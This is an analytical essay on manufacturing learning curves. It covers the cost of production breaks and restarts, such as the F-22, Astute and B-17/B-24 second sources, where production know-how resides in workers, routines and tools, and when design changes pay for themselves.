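Because the curve is so flat by the hundredth airplane, a 31 percent loss of learning sends the plant back 90 airplanes. The plant has lost 89 percent of its experience stock in six months, or about 31 percent a month. Benkard estimated a loss of 4 percent a month for the L-1011, and at that rate the same break would raise hours by only about 8 percent. Either a plant loses experience far faster when its line is stopped than when it is slow, or the scores in the example are too high.

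Only the hours in this calculation come from production records. Staff lists and tool inventories can inform some of the scores, but the weights and most of the losses are the analyst's judgment. *A Closed-Form Solution for the Production-Break Retrograde Method* therefore describes the result as a ballpark figure. In his own example, also for a six-month break, Anderlohr weighted the five categories equally and calculated a loss of 50 percent. He assumed that a quarter of the trained workers had left, that the rest had lost a third of their learning, and that continuity was lost entirely because the plant had dismantled its workstations. The loss of methods is 50 percent in an example by Miller (2019), compared with 7 percent in GAO's.

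These choices greatly affect the estimate. With Anderlohr's scores, the first airplane after the break would take 61,300 hours instead of 46,500. Under a 1957 Air Force model, which considered only the length of the break, it would take 26,800 hours, as long as the plant's 60th airplane had taken.

The method can do better on small products with good records. In 1988 the Aerospace Corporation, a research organization, published a more detailed version with default scores drawn from past aircraft, space and missile programs. The corporation tested this version on actual breaks of 3 to 28 months in making components for the Minuteman missile. In one set of data the estimates were off by about 8 percent on average and 15 percent at most. The test was fairly easy, since some of the default scores also came from missile programs.

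### Penalties that producers recorded

Few published figures compare production after a break with what the same line would have needed without one. One such figure is for the AH-1G, an American attack helicopter. The Army bought 838 of them in three lots, then bought 244 more after a 13-month break. The later helicopters cost 23.9 percent more on average than the original learning curve would have given. When the Army planned another order in 1973, it used the same 23.9 percent, even though this break was at least two years long.

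Birkler also describes a shipbuilder's claim that the Pentagon's contract auditors examined in the 1970s. The company put the cost of interruptions at about 0.44 percent a month for cargo ships and 0.45 percent for landing ships, or roughly 10 percent for the 22-month cargo ship break and 6 percent for the 14-month landing ship break. Because the company was claiming compensation, it had no reason to set these figures low. The auditors concluded that most of the learning a yard will lose is lost within the first 14 months. They thought a yard would never lose the greater part of its learning, which was recorded in documents about past problems and about how to schedule and lay out the work.

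Birkler's own evidence is the broadest. It covers seven programs that stopped and restarted, including the C-5 transport, the U-2 spy plane and the AGM-65 missile, and three more for which companies had prepared restart proposals. The table gives averages for the hours that recur with each unit.

| Type of labor | Cases | First unit after restart, as a share of the original first unit | Original curve | Curve after restart | Original unit that took as long |
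|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 10 | 52% | 80% | 88% | 11th |
| Quality control | 4 | 52% | 76% | 84% | 6th |
| Tooling | 3 | 40% | 69% | 74% | 7th |
| Engineering | 3 | 29% | 61% | 79% | 21st |

Birkler presents these results as good news, because a restarted program needed about half as much production labor at the start as the original one did. That is the right comparison for a government choosing between an old airplane and a new one. It is a poor measure of the relearning penalty, because a first unit after the restart that takes as long as the original 11th usually takes far longer than the last unit before the break.

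The curves were also flatter after a restart, while Anderlohr's method, like other early models, assumes that the slope stays the same. The companies explained that a new program improves quickly as it solves early problems such as late drawings, faulty tools and missing parts, and a restarted program has fewer of these to solve. If the plant in the example restarted at 52,000 hours on an 88 percent curve, its next 100 airplanes would take about 35 percent more labor than without a break. This is close to the 42 percent from the Anderlohr calculation, but the agreement is partly luck. The individual restarts began at points on the original curve ranging from the 2nd unit to the 32nd, and three of the ten figures for production labor are estimates from proposals, not recorded hours.

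### Forecasts for the F-22

The most detailed breakdown of what a production break would cost is a forecast. In *Ending F-22A Production* (2010), RAND estimated what the US Air Force would pay, in 2008 dollars, for 75 more F-22 stealth fighters under different plans.

| Plan | Average cost per aircraft | Total for 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at 20 a year | $173 million | $13.0 billion |
| Build 5 a year for three years, then speed up | $213 million | $16.0 billion |
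| Stop for two years, then restart | $227 million | $17.0 billion |

The break raises the average cost by 31 percent. RAND's text gives 40 percent. That figure matches the totals that include expected inflation, so it penalizes the later deliveries twice.

Only about $0.4 billion of the extra $4.0 billion pays directly for stopping and restarting the line. The largest item is requalifying suppliers, at $129 million (range $40 million to $281 million). Keeping about 100 key people through the gap would cost $65 million, and rehiring and training the others $56 million. Another $0.9 billion goes to support, spare parts and similar items, mostly because production takes more years. That includes replacing parts that suppliers discontinue, a problem that continues while the line is idle.

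The remaining $2.6 billion comes from airframes, electronics and engines that cost more to build. Lost learning explains only part of this increase, because the restarted line would also begin at a low rate of 5 aircraft a year. The second plan, which keeps the line running slowly for three years, costs $3.0 billion more than continuing at full rate. A complete stop would make each aircraft only 7 percent more expensive than under that plan. A government that keeps a line running slowly to avoid a relearning penalty may therefore save very little compared with stopping it.

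RAND based its estimate of lost learning on seven programs from Birkler's data, three of which were proposals. In production labor, the share of earlier units that still counted after the break ranged from 0.8 to 38.1 percent and averaged 13.6 percent. Programs that kept more of their learning improved more slowly afterwards. RAND built this relationship into its model, so the forecast for building the aircraft barely changes with the share used, staying between $11.4 billion and $11.7 billion. The relationship explains only 39 percent of the variation among the seven programs, which is weak support for a forecast this large.

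The companies that built the F-22 also supplied some of the inputs to RAND's estimate, including future labor rates and judgments about which suppliers a production gap would endanger. They did not want RAND to survey the suppliers directly. The companies stood to gain from continued orders, and a high estimate of the restart cost strengthened the case for those orders.

The Air Force had the opposite interest when it made its own estimate in 2016, several years after production had ended. Rogoway and Trevithick (2018), in *Here's The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret*, report that the Air Force put the start-up costs of building 194 more F-22s at $9.9 billion and repeatedly warned that the money might come from the newer F-35. Redesigning four subsystems accounted for $5.8 billion of this, although one of the four was a placeholder for problems that might turn up. Requalifying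 suppliers would take $1.2 billion and refurbishing the tooling $0.2 billion. About 95 percent of the tooling still existed, but the radar and the engine were out of production. The Air Force never restarted the line, so there are no actual costs to compare with either forecast.

### Submarines in Britain and the United States

Britain's Astute program, which RAND reviewed in a 2011 volume of its series *Learning from Experience*, is often cited as a warning against gaps between programs. The design of these nuclear attack submarines ran into trouble almost 20 years after the design of the previous class, the Vanguard. By then, employment at the shipyard in Barrow had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Many approved suppliers had left the industry, and most of the parts that the designers had planned to reuse were no longer available. By 2009 the program was 53 percent, or £1.35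 billion, over its original contract price, and the first submarine was 57 months late.

That 53 percent is an actual overrun, but it is not a relearning penalty. It compares cost with a contract price that both sides had set too low, and the Astute was a new design, not an old one that the yard was building again. Several other things went wrong at the same time:

- The Ministry of Defence handed responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine, and cut its own staff at the yard from 50 people to 4.
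- New design software, which the ministry expected to save labor, increased it.
- Construction began with few drawings complete. The contract paid for installed pipe and cable, so workers installed them early and later had to rip them out.

Experienced people might have prevented some of these mistakes, so the gap probably contributed to the overrun through more than the loss of shop-floor skills. RAND criticized both the ministry and the builder for not allowing for the gap in their estimates of cost and time, but it did not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap.

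The yard recovered partly with help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. From 2003, about 100 of its designers and managers worked on the Astute. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught staff at Barrow to fit out hull sections before joining them together. Britain could get this help because its ally, the United States, had kept building submarines.

The United States now has a different problem, speeding up a line that is already running. According to *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), the Navy ordered two Virginia-class attack submarines a year from 2011 to 2024 and one in 2025, and each costs about $5.0 billion when the Navy orders two a year. But the yards were completing only 1.2 to 1.4 a year, Fox News reported in December 2025, so the backlog grew. In July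 2026 the Navy awarded $76.6 billion for nine more Virginias and five of the larger Columbia class, according to *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines* (Ceder, 2026). Two months later, the admiral in charge of submarine programs set out a plan to reach the Navy's delivery goals in 2031 or 2032, described in *US Navy’s 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries* (Willett, 2026).

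These figures suggest that steady orders are not enough to expand production quickly, even on a line that has never closed. If a new shipyard worker needs three to five years of training, a yard that starts hiring in 2026 will not get the full benefit of those hires until around 2030. None of these figures measures the cost of a break in production.

### What successful restarts had kept

Restarting a production line can take much less one-time labor than starting it did. For the C-5, Birkler reports that this labor, such as preparing tools and engineering drawings, came to 11 percent of what the original program had needed, even though the new model had a new wing. Lockheed had kept making spare parts and maintaining the existing planes during the break, so it still had people who knew the aircraft and suppliers who made its parts.

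Storing tooling can also save a lot of money. After the government canceled the B-1A bomber, its manufacturer, Rockwell, spent about $10 million of its own money to keep special tools. It later estimated that this had saved about $1 billion on the B-1B. The estimate is the company's own, but even a tenth of that saving would have been ten times what Rockwell spent. Manufacturers consulted by RAND listed 40 things worth keeping, such as drawings, test procedures and lists of suppliers. They considered 26 essential, and only three of those, all tools or gauges, were expensive to store. For the F-22, Graser, Brancato and colleagues (2011) found in *Retaining F-22A Tooling* that keeping all the government's special tools would cost only $17 million more upfront than keeping some of them.

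### What predicts a large penalty

Birkler found that the length of a break had no significant effect on recurring labor after a restart. Manufacturers at a 1992 RAND workshop explained this much as the auditors did, saying that a plant loses whatever learning it is going to lose in the first year or two. The aircraft breaks lasted from about a year to a couple of decades, so most of the loss would already have happened in nearly all of them. The original program's first-unit hours and learning-curve slope did predict the hours for the first restarted unit.

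Lockheed found that some learning survived even a ten-year gap in production, provided the approach to tooling stayed the same. This is hard to reconcile with decay at a constant rate. A loss of 4 percent a month would leave less than 1 percent of the experience stock after ten years, and the plant would almost be starting again. Part of a plant's experience seems to disappear soon after its workforce disperses, while another part lasts as long as the tools and documents are usable.

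The length of a break matters more for the one-time costs. When Birkler included these, longer breaks did make restarts more expensive. The Air Force's forecast for the F-22 suggests why, since redesigning subsystems makes up more than half of the start-up cost. Tools can be stored for years, but electronics will be outdated by then.

Closely related work during the break appears to matter most. Maintaining C-5s preserved C-5 skills. Barrow designed and built surface ships between its submarine classes, which saved some jobs but did little to preserve submarine skills and left fewer designers free for the Astute. The largest penalties are therefore likely where the workers and suppliers have gone, the drawings no longer match what the plant built, and the product needs redesigning before production resumes.

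The recorded restarts probably make breaks look cheaper than they are, because governments and companies restart lines when it seems practical, and the lines hardest to revive mostly stayed closed. In all of Birkler's cases, the original manufacturer was still in business and could hire trained or easily trainable workers.

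## Where production know-how resides

A plant's production know-how resides in its workers, routines and equipment. A riveter can feel when a joint is tight, and a supervisor remembers which supplier's brackets need filing. Routines include written procedures, team habits and records of past faults. People who solve a problem often build the solution into a tool, a fixture or the layout of the plant. When a line restarts after a long break, it depends on the know-how that remains in its tools, documents and returning workers.

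Thought experiments help to separate these carriers. If a plant replaced all its production workers overnight with competent strangers but kept its managers, records and machines, the rise in hours per unit would measure the know-how that only the workers had. If the original workers instead moved to an empty building and had to equip it again with standard tools, the rise would measure what the old tools and layout contributed. A third case tests routines: another company copies the building, machines and manuals but hires its own staff and managers. Compared with the plant that replaced its workers, this one would lack only the original managers' unwritten habits, so any extra hours per unit would measure the value of those routines.

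By its hundredth airplane, the plant in the earlier examples had cut its hours from 100,000 to 22,700. If the next one took 30,000 hours after a complete change of workers, the plant would have lost 9 percent of that saving. The losses in the different tests need not add up to 100 percent. A fixture is useless to people who don't know how to load it, so removing either the fixture or the workers who know how to use it could add back the same hours.

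No company has run these experiments, but some have unintentionally come close. Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle lost many of its experienced men during the war, yet the labor hours it needed per bomber kept falling. The turnover was gradual, though, and the newcomers could learn from the people around them.

### A second shift of newcomers

A car plant came closer to replacing its workers overnight. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) follows the plant through a model year in which it made about 190,000 cars. The carmaker had just redesigned the car, rearranged the line and organized the workers into teams, so the plant had much to learn. It had installed its equipment before production began and hardly changed it afterwards. New capital therefore can't explain the improvement, though it might at Calship.

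Software in the plant recorded several hundred operations on each car, including the torque applied to certain bolts. Levitt and colleagues measured defects rather than hours because managers often changed the speed of the line to suit demand. Cars averaged about 70 defects each in mid-August, about 20 eight weeks later and about 10 by the following summer. Each doubling of cumulative output reduced defects by 19 percent. Inspectors who checked finished cars at random also found far fewer faults, so workers had not simply stopped reporting them.

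A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had spent the previous week watching the first shift at their future stations. They started with slightly fewer defects per car than the first shift had at the time, and over the year they averaged 5 to 10 percent fewer. If most of the know-how had been in the first shift's workers, the second shift should have started with about 70 defects per car. Epple, Argote and Murphy had found a similar transfer between shifts in 1996.

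The first shift may have taught the second during the week of watching. Levitt and colleagues can't rule this out, but the second shift would have had to absorb nearly two months of learning in that week. They add that even perfect teaching would have made the newcomers no better than the first shift. This argument is weaker, since one shift can have fewer defects than another for reasons unrelated to know-how.

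Defects also depended more on the station than on who worked there. A fifth of the stations caused more than 80 percent of all defects. Of the stations in the worst fifth on the first shift in a given week, nearly two-thirds were also in the worst fifth on the second shift, where different people did the work, compared with the one-fifth expected by chance. More than half of the worst stations early in the year were still among the worst at the end, so bad batches of parts, which could affect both shifts in the same week, probably don't fully explain the overlap.

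Absences had little effect on defects. When a department had twice its usual number of absences, its defects rose by about 11 percent. Keeping absences all year at the low level that the plant achieved a quarter of the time would have reduced average defects by only about 1 percent. These results are weak evidence about what would happen if everyone left, because team members rotated through one another's tasks and could cover for a missing colleague.

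The same experienced workers did much worse when the product changed. After 17 weeks the plant introduced a second version of the car, which at first had far more defects than the original but matched it within four weeks. A third version followed 13 weeks later and still had about 16 defects per car at the end of the year, compared with 8 for the other two. General skill at assembling cars or working as a team was therefore not enough to keep defects low. But workers can also have skills that apply to only one version, so this finding alone does not show that the know-how resides in equipment or procedures.

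The plant had a routine for passing on what individual workers learned. Each team wrote its problems on a whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers came to fix those they could at a reasonable cost. A worker who complained that a bolt was hard to reach might get a longer wrench, which the next shift could use without knowing why it was there. In the published version of the study, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) conclude that workers were important in acquiring the knowledge but did not retain most of it.

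The comparison of shifts can't separate equipment from routines, because the second shift inherited both. It also can't show how much of the know-how lay with the plant's managers and engineers, because they stayed when the second shift arrived. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with equations that allow for forgetting, which imply that the plant lost 3 to 7 percent of its experience stock each week. Know-how in tools should last longer than that. But allowing for forgetting hardly improved the fit, and the estimate from weekly data was compatible with no loss.

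### A furnace that nearly doubled its output

Hendel and Spiegel (2014), in *Small Steps for Workers, a Giant Leap for Productivity*, studied a plant where equipment and staff both changed little and output still rose by 91 percent. The plant is a melt shop, which melts scrap in an electric furnace and casts the steel into bars called billets. It ran day and night with the same furnace and had almost no labor turnover. Its output rose from 321 tons a day in 1997 to 613 in 2008. By the end, the furnace was running 96 percent of the time instead of 78, completing 23.7 batches per full day instead of 17.3, and yielding 26.9 tons per batch instead of 23.6. These gains multiply:

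1.225 × 1.37 × 1.139 = 1.91

Hendel and Spiegel looked for jumps in output after each stoppage for new equipment and each change in the workers' bonus scheme. Equipment accounted for 15 percent of the gain in output and bonuses for 18 percent. The remaining two-thirds came to about 4 percent growth a year, which cumulative output explained no better than a steady trend did.

Managers credited trial and error. A heavier heat-resistant lining in the furnace lasts for more batches but leaves less room for scrap. A longer electric arc melts the scrap faster but can damage the lining. Loading more scrap yields more steel per batch but makes an electrode more likely to break, which stops the furnace. The best compromise differs between melt shops even with the same equipment, so each shop has to find its own.

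Some of the gain clearly came from a change of routine. Between 1997 and 2001, managers cut planned maintenance from one day a week to about eight hours every two weeks. If a day means 24 hours, this freed 12 percent of the shop's time, or about two-thirds of the increase in running time.

A buyer of an identical furnace in 1997 would not have got the extra 292 tons a day. But the same workers stayed throughout, so it is unclear whether the know-how ended up in procedures or in people. The evidence for trial and error is also indirect, consisting mainly of the managers' accounts and the gradual rise in output. If a new transformer needed months of adjustment before it raised output, much of its benefit would count as unexplained.

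Economists have credited workers with more of the productivity gains at similar plants. Hendel and Spiegel cite an Indian rail mill where output per shift rose 28 percent between 2000 and 2003. Das and colleagues attributed more than half of that increase to training that helped workers avoid mistakes and machine breakdowns. Bessen argued that productivity rose at a 19th-century textile mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, because the mill switched to more experienced workers. The mill had long been a standard example of learning from experience.

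### Which improvements last

Agrawal and Muthulingam (2015), in *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, examined 2,732 quality projects at 295 companies that supplied a carmaker. They found that know-how built into technology faded more slowly than know-how in routines or people. Quality gains from production experience faded by more than 16 percent a year, and gains from deliberate projects by 13 percent. A loss of 16 percent a year is about 1.4 percent a month, well below Benkard's 4 percent for the L-1011.

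One reason may be that equipment works the same way whoever uses it. A fixture that accepts a part only the right way round stops a newcomer from inserting it wrongly, while a checklist helps only if people keep following it. Another reason, which Agrawal gives in *Research*, a University of Illinois News Bureau release, is that earlier improvements may no longer apply when a supplier changes its products or methods. Gains from quality assurance projects did not fade, unlike gains from improving the production process.

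In *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Quality Knowledge Gained Through Spillover?*, Agrawal, Mukherjee and Muthulingam (2020) examined 191 suppliers that served both a carmaker and a maker of commercial vehicles. When one customer helped a supplier improve, the other sometimes benefited too. They found that these spillover gains faded by 19 percent a year, compared with 11 percent for gains from working directly with the supplier. As in the earlier study, know-how in routines faded faster than know-how in technology, but this time it also faded faster than know-how in people.

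### When the crew is the main carrier

Ambulance companies have less equipment and routine to rely on when people leave. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet studied crews who answered accident and injury calls in Mississippi, measuring performance by the time from alert to hospital arrival. The average was 36 minutes, and paramedics with 50 percent more experience were about 40 seconds faster. Three months later, 77 percent of a paramedic's experience still counted toward the company's performance if the paramedic had stayed, but only 37 percent if the paramedic had left. Turnover therefore accounted for about 62 percent of the companies' forgetting.

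Dispatchers send the nearest available ambulance, so a company can't match its best people to the hardest cases. Injuries and routes also vary from call to call, so a paramedic who has learned to judge an injury quickly has few ways to pass that skill on to a successor.

### Copying a bomber plant

Bomber production in the Second World War comes closest to the experiment of copying a plant elsewhere. The companies that designed the bombers could not build enough of them, so the government brought in other plants. *Second Source Manufacturing* (Johnstone 2022) compared labor hours per pound of aircraft at nine of these plants with those at the lead plant for each bomber. As in the Anderlohr method, a 100 percent loss of learning means starting again from the hours of the first unit, which here is the lead plant's first bomber.

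| Bomber | New plant | Bombers already built by the lead plant | Learning lost | Lead plant's bomber that took as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 | Lockheed, Burbank | 1,495 | 2% | 457th |
| B-17 | Douglas, Long Beach | 1,073 | 12% | 54th |
| B-24 | Consolidated, Fort Worth | 188 | 3% | 113th |
| B-24 | Douglas, Tulsa | 1,433 | 47% | 5th |
| B-24 | North American, Dallas | 1,897 | 54% | 4th |
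| B-24 | Ford, Willow Run | 680 | 106% | 1st |
| B-29 | Boeing, Renton | 87 | 14% | 19th |
| B-29 | Martin, Omaha | 267 | 36% | 6th |
| B-29 | Bell, Marietta | 56 | 49% | 3rd |

The average loss of learning was 36 percent, but even a small loss can mean a large setback, as with production breaks. Douglas lost only 12 percent of what Boeing had learned about the B-17, yet its first bombers took about four times as many hours per pound as Boeing's learning curve gives for that point.

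The plants that did best received experienced staff or shared improvements as well as drawings. Fort Worth and Renton belonged to the companies that ran the lead plants, and both started with managers and engineers from older plants. For the B-17, Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed's subsidiary Vega formed a committee with the government to coordinate drawings, schedules and inspection standards, and to share improvements. The B-24 had no such committee. North American received inadequate drawings from Ford and eventually redrew them all.

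Ford had already had the same trouble with Consolidated's drawings, and had to redo 30,000 of them because the details did not agree. Consolidated's skilled workers had resolved such discrepancies on the shop floor, so part of the design existed only in their heads. Ford also made 21,000 jigs and fixtures but used only 11,000, because the rest followed faulty drawings or became obsolete as the design changed. Its first bombers took more hours per pound to build than Consolidated's first had.

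But Ford had rejected Consolidated's way of building the B-24, which relied on skilled fitting, in favor of the precise tooling and assembly lines of the car industry. It eventually needed only 0.16 hours per pound, a third of the best figure at Consolidated's lead plant in San Diego. Much of the initial loss therefore came from adopting a better method, although Ford also had the advantage of building more B-24s than anyone else. Eight of the nine new plants eventually caught up with the lead plant's learning curve, and three of them, including Willow Run, beat its lowest hours.

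Johnstone, an analyst at Lockheed Martin, also examined six aircraft components that moved to a second producer within the past 30 years. The companies tried hard to share what they knew, but the loss still averaged 38 percent and ranged from 23 to 56 percent. The data are proprietary, so outsiders can't check what was special about each case. Labor hours can also understate the loss, because a lead company sometimes supplies parts for its partner's first units.

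### Why the answer differs by industry

Part of the explanation is how often the work repeats. At full capacity, one shift at the car plant made 400 to 500 cars a day, so a badly arranged job would cause trouble again within minutes, and a fix would help hundreds of times a day. An L-1011 crew that needed four weeks for an assembly could do it only about a dozen times a year. With so few repetitions, it is rarely worth building a special tool for each difficulty, and the know-how tends to stay with the crew. This may be why moving people between jobs was costly at Lockheed, while the car plant deliberately rotated its team members through different tasks every day.

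How closely a plant measures its process also matters. The car plant's software traced each fault to a station, so managers could find its source without relying on anyone's memory. The melt shop also kept detailed daily records, but the damage a setting does may appear only when the lining wears out many batches later, after other settings have changed. The ambulance records contain the length of each call and the treatment given, but not the judgments that made one crew faster than another.

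The outcome a study measures can also affect where it finds know-how. Research that David and Brachet cite found that people who are out of practice lose speed sooner than accuracy. The car plant study measured defects, while most studies of ships and airplanes measured hours. The plant's second shift matched the first in defects from the beginning but took three weeks to reach the same output. A study of hours at the plant might have found more know-how in the workers.

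### Copying, teaching and rediscovering

Once know-how is recorded in a drawing, a machine setting or a robot's program, a company can copy it cheaply. Ten plants can use the same corrected drawing. But copies repeat any flaws in the original record, and Consolidated's drawings were accurate enough for its own workers but not for Ford's. Some records are also of limited use elsewhere, such as furnace settings that suit only one melt shop.

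Know-how in people spreads more slowly, because someone has to teach it. If each new plant needs 50 experienced engineers to start up, ten need 500, and the old plant has to do without them. Teaching seems to have hurt quality even within one building. While the car plant's second shift was ramping up, defects on the first shift were about 15 percent higher than its experience would predict, possibly because the people who normally solved its problems were busy with the newcomers. A company that can't get teachers has to rediscover what the original workers knew, and its first units will be slow and expensive to make.

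In *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, the technology writer Dan Wang distinguishes tools and explicit instructions from process knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down. He thinks people overrate how much knowledge tools and documents contain. Someone who has never cooked will probably not make a great dish, even with a well-equipped kitchen and a very detailed recipe. Similarly, any company with enough money can buy chipmaking machines, but its staff also have to know many details, such as how to store the silicon wafers and how much current to use at each stage. In Wang's view, new tools and designs are mainly signs of a workforce's accumulated experience, which disappears when factories close.

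Wang's example of how to preserve production know-how is the Ise Grand Shrine in Japan. Its caretakers have torn down the wooden building and rebuilt it every 20 years for 1,200 years, so that each generation can teach the next how to build it.

Wang argues from examples rather than measurements, but the view is compatible with what happened at the car plant. The second shift joined a working factory whose managers, engineers and first shift were already in place. When a factory closes, its owner sells or scraps the machines, nobody keeps the drawings up to date, and the people who could explain them find other jobs. The know-how held in the machines, drawings and people is then lost at about the same time, and a study of a plant that stays open can't measure that loss.

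Willow Run is evidence both for and against Wang. Ford's trouble with the drawings supports the claim that instructions leave out a great deal. Yet Ford, a carmaker, eventually built the B-24 with far less labor than the company that designed it. Ford had decades of process knowledge from mass-producing cars. A country that has stopped making a product can therefore probably learn to make it again if it still has good records and people who build similar things. If it has lost those people, it may need teachers from abroad, as the British submarine yard at Barrow did when Electric Boat sent its designers.

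## The tradeoff between improving a design and learning to build it

Most producers keep changing their products, which violates the learning curve's assumption that a plant keeps making the same one. A new wing may be better, but the jigs, drawings and habits that suited the old one lose some of their value. When Lockheed shortened the L-1011, only about 70 percent of its experience with the standard planes carried over.

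Some design changes, such as adding guns to a bomber, make a product better for its users. These usually add labor, so the producer has to weigh them against what the buyer gains. Other changes make the product easier to build. At Willow Run, Ford replaced some riveted parts with cast ones, according to the Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Such a change has to save more labor than the plant loses when some of its experience no longer applies. Faults can also force a change, as cracked hulls did with the Liberty ships. A fault costs much less to fix if it appears before many units need repair, which is why it was risky to build the F-35 fighter while still testing it.

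### How many units a change needs to pay for itself

Suppose a plant has made *n* units when it changes the design. It keeps a share *s* of its experience, and the new design takes a fraction *g* less labor at any given level of experience. The *k*-th unit after the change then takes this many hours:

(1 − g) · a · (s·n + k)^b

With the old design, the same unit would have taken a · (n + k)^b hours. The new design takes less labor per unit once

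(s·n + k) / (n + k) > r, where r = (1 − g)^(−1/b)

On an 80 percent curve, −1/b is about 3.1, so *r* is 0.72 for a saving of 10 percent. A plant that keeps more than 72 percent of its experience is better off from the first unit. Otherwise, its hours per unit match what they would have been under the old design when *k* reaches n · (r − s)/(1 − r), and it must build still more units to recover the extra hours it has spent by then.

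The plant in the earlier examples took 22,700 hours to build its hundredth airplane. Suppose it then makes a design change that keeps half its experience and cuts the hours needed at any given level of experience by 10 percent. The next airplane takes 25,400 hours instead of 22,600. After about 80 airplanes, the new design takes no more hours per airplane than the old one would have, but by then the plant has spent about 76,000 extra hours. It recovers them about 225 airplanes after the change. The table gives the number of airplanes needed to recover the extra hours for other changes, also made after the hundredth airplane.

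| Experience kept | 5% labor saving | 10% labor saving | 20% labor saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 305 | 15 | pays at once |
| 50% | 1,010 | 225 | pays at once |
| 30% | 2,140 | 580 | 105 |

New tooling can greatly delay the point at which a design change breaks even. If the change that keeps 70 percent of experience and saves 10 percent of labor also requires 200,000 hours of tooling work, about as much labor as nine airplanes, it breaks even after 235 airplanes instead of 15.

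Without such one-time costs, the figures in the table grow in proportion to the number of units already made, so disruptive changes are best made early. At constant output, the change that keeps half the experience and saves 10 percent takes about two and a quarter times the plant's age to pay for itself. That is just over two years for a one-year-old plant and 23 years for a ten-year-old plant. If cumulative output doubles every year, the same change pays for itself in 1.7 years, whatever the plant's age.

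Judging frequent design changes one at a time makes them look worse than they are, because the next change would have destroyed part of the old experience anyway. Suppose a plant changes its design every 100 airplanes, and each change destroys half its experience but cuts the labor needed at any given level of experience by 10 percent. The plant's total labor falls below that of an unchanged design only after about 550 airplanes, but the thousandth airplane takes 7,000 hours instead of 10,800. These gains depend on engineers continuing to find savings of 10 percent, which gets harder as a design matures.

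### Ford's Model T

Ford, with its Model T, is the best-known example of a company that learned to make one design so well that it struggled to make another. William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne used this example in 1974 to warn managers against pursuing the learning curve single-mindedly, according to AcaWiki's *Limits of the learning curve*. They argued that concentrating on cutting costs makes a company less able to innovate or respond to competitors' innovations.

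The cost-cutting worked for a long time. Commoncog, a business website, reports that the car's average list price fell from $3,300 in 1909 to $950 in 1922, both in 1958 dollars, while annual output rose from 18,000 cars to 1.3 million. These figures are prices, not costs, and Henry Ford liked to cut the price first and then look for ways to lower the cost.

The design was less fixed than the story suggests. *Henry Ford and the Model T* (Alizon, Shooter and Simpson, 2008) shows that the company changed the car every year to speed up production, cut costs, attract buyers or suit different suppliers. For instance, Ford replaced hand levers with pedals in 1909 and began covering the wooden bodies with sheet steel in 1911. But every version shared an underbody that included the engine, transmission and wheels, and Ford deliberately kept the connections between the parts the same, so it could improve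 one part or offer a new body without changing the rest. Outside firms bought the bare underbody and turned it into ambulances, tractors and milk wagons.

Replacing the underbody was much more disruptive. By the 1920s it no longer gave buyers the power and handling they wanted, and Ford ended Model T production in May 1927 after 15 million cars. Workers and factories then sat idle for six months while the company retooled for the Model A, according to The Henry Ford's *Ford Model A Tudor on Assembly Line, Ford Rouge Plant, Dearborn, Michigan*. AcaWiki's summary of Abernathy and Wayne puts the retooling at a year. Time magazine calculated from Ford's filings that the company's accumulated surplus fell by $72 million during 1928, not counting the profits it might have made. Chevrolet built more cars than Ford that year.

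That was a heavy loss, but Ford still had 89 percent of its surplus. The episode is weak evidence that the learning curve itself kept the company on the old design. Henry Ford gave up the Model T only after sales had fallen and his staff had pleaded with him, so some of the delay was his own decision. A company that designs the successor while the old model still sells well might lose just as much experience but avoid closing its factories for months. Once buyers had begun to leave, the old design's low cost was worth much less, so a comparison of labor hours alone would have understated the case for changing.

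### Bomber blocks and modification centers

When the United States began to rearm in 1940, aircraft makers asked the government to freeze designs so they could mass-produce them. The Air Corps hoped to build its program around a few proven models, but combat made that impossible, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. Crews kept asking for more armor, guns and fuel, and needed different equipment in the desert and the Arctic.

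The Army compromised by letting the factories build a standard airplane and altering the finished ones elsewhere. The first modification center opened in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942. There were eventually 28, though never all at once, and they employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. The aircraft companies were too busy to run them all, so the Army turned to commercial airlines, which had maintenance shops. Modifying an airplane could take a dozen hours or many hundreds.

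Factories also grouped engineering changes by numbered blocks of aircraft, usually 100 to 200 per block, according to Vintage Aviation News' *Setting the Record Straight*. Once a factory had built a change into its line, the modification centers could stop making that change and turn to newer ones.

The break-even model can help show when this arrangement makes sense. Suppose a change made after the hundredth airplane adds no labor in itself but makes the plant lose 10 percent of its experience. The next 100 airplanes then take 47,500 extra hours, or 475 each. A modification center saves labor if it can make the change in fewer than 475 hours per airplane. Otherwise, the factory should make the change on the line, preferably together with others that disrupt the same work. The Army also used the centers because it could not accept production delays. It began moving more changes back to the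 assembly lines in the summer of 1944, when output was high enough to risk delays.

The plants' figures for hours per airplane exclude labor at the modification centers, so the wartime learning curves show the factory labor needed to build a standard bomber, not the total labor needed to get one ready for combat.

Boeing still made many changes on the line. Mishina counts 1,549 engineering changes to the three mass-produced versions of the B-17, or one for every four or five bombers. Few of them were meant to make the airplane easier to build, yet labor hours fell by 89 percent. If each change had destroyed just 1 percent of the plant's experience, the stock of experience could never have exceeded the equivalent of about 440 bombers, and labor hours should have levelled off early. Either most of the changes destroyed far less experience than that, or, as Mishina believes, the plant improved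 for reasons that had little to do with accumulated experience.

The B-17E was the most disruptive redesign, making about three-quarters of Boeing's tools obsolete, but it came before mass production. Boeing had built only 134 B-17s by then, so it had relatively little experience to lose.

Boeing's plant was also easier to rearrange than Ford's. Its crews moved between stationary subassemblies and cranes carried the finished sections, so the building needed little fixed equipment. At Willow Run, Ford installed permanent steel dies, elaborate fixtures and moving conveyors for the B-24 before production had settled, so each design change required slow and expensive updates to the line. The trouble lasted into 1943, by which time critics were calling the plant "Will it Run". Faulty drawings also contributed to the delay.

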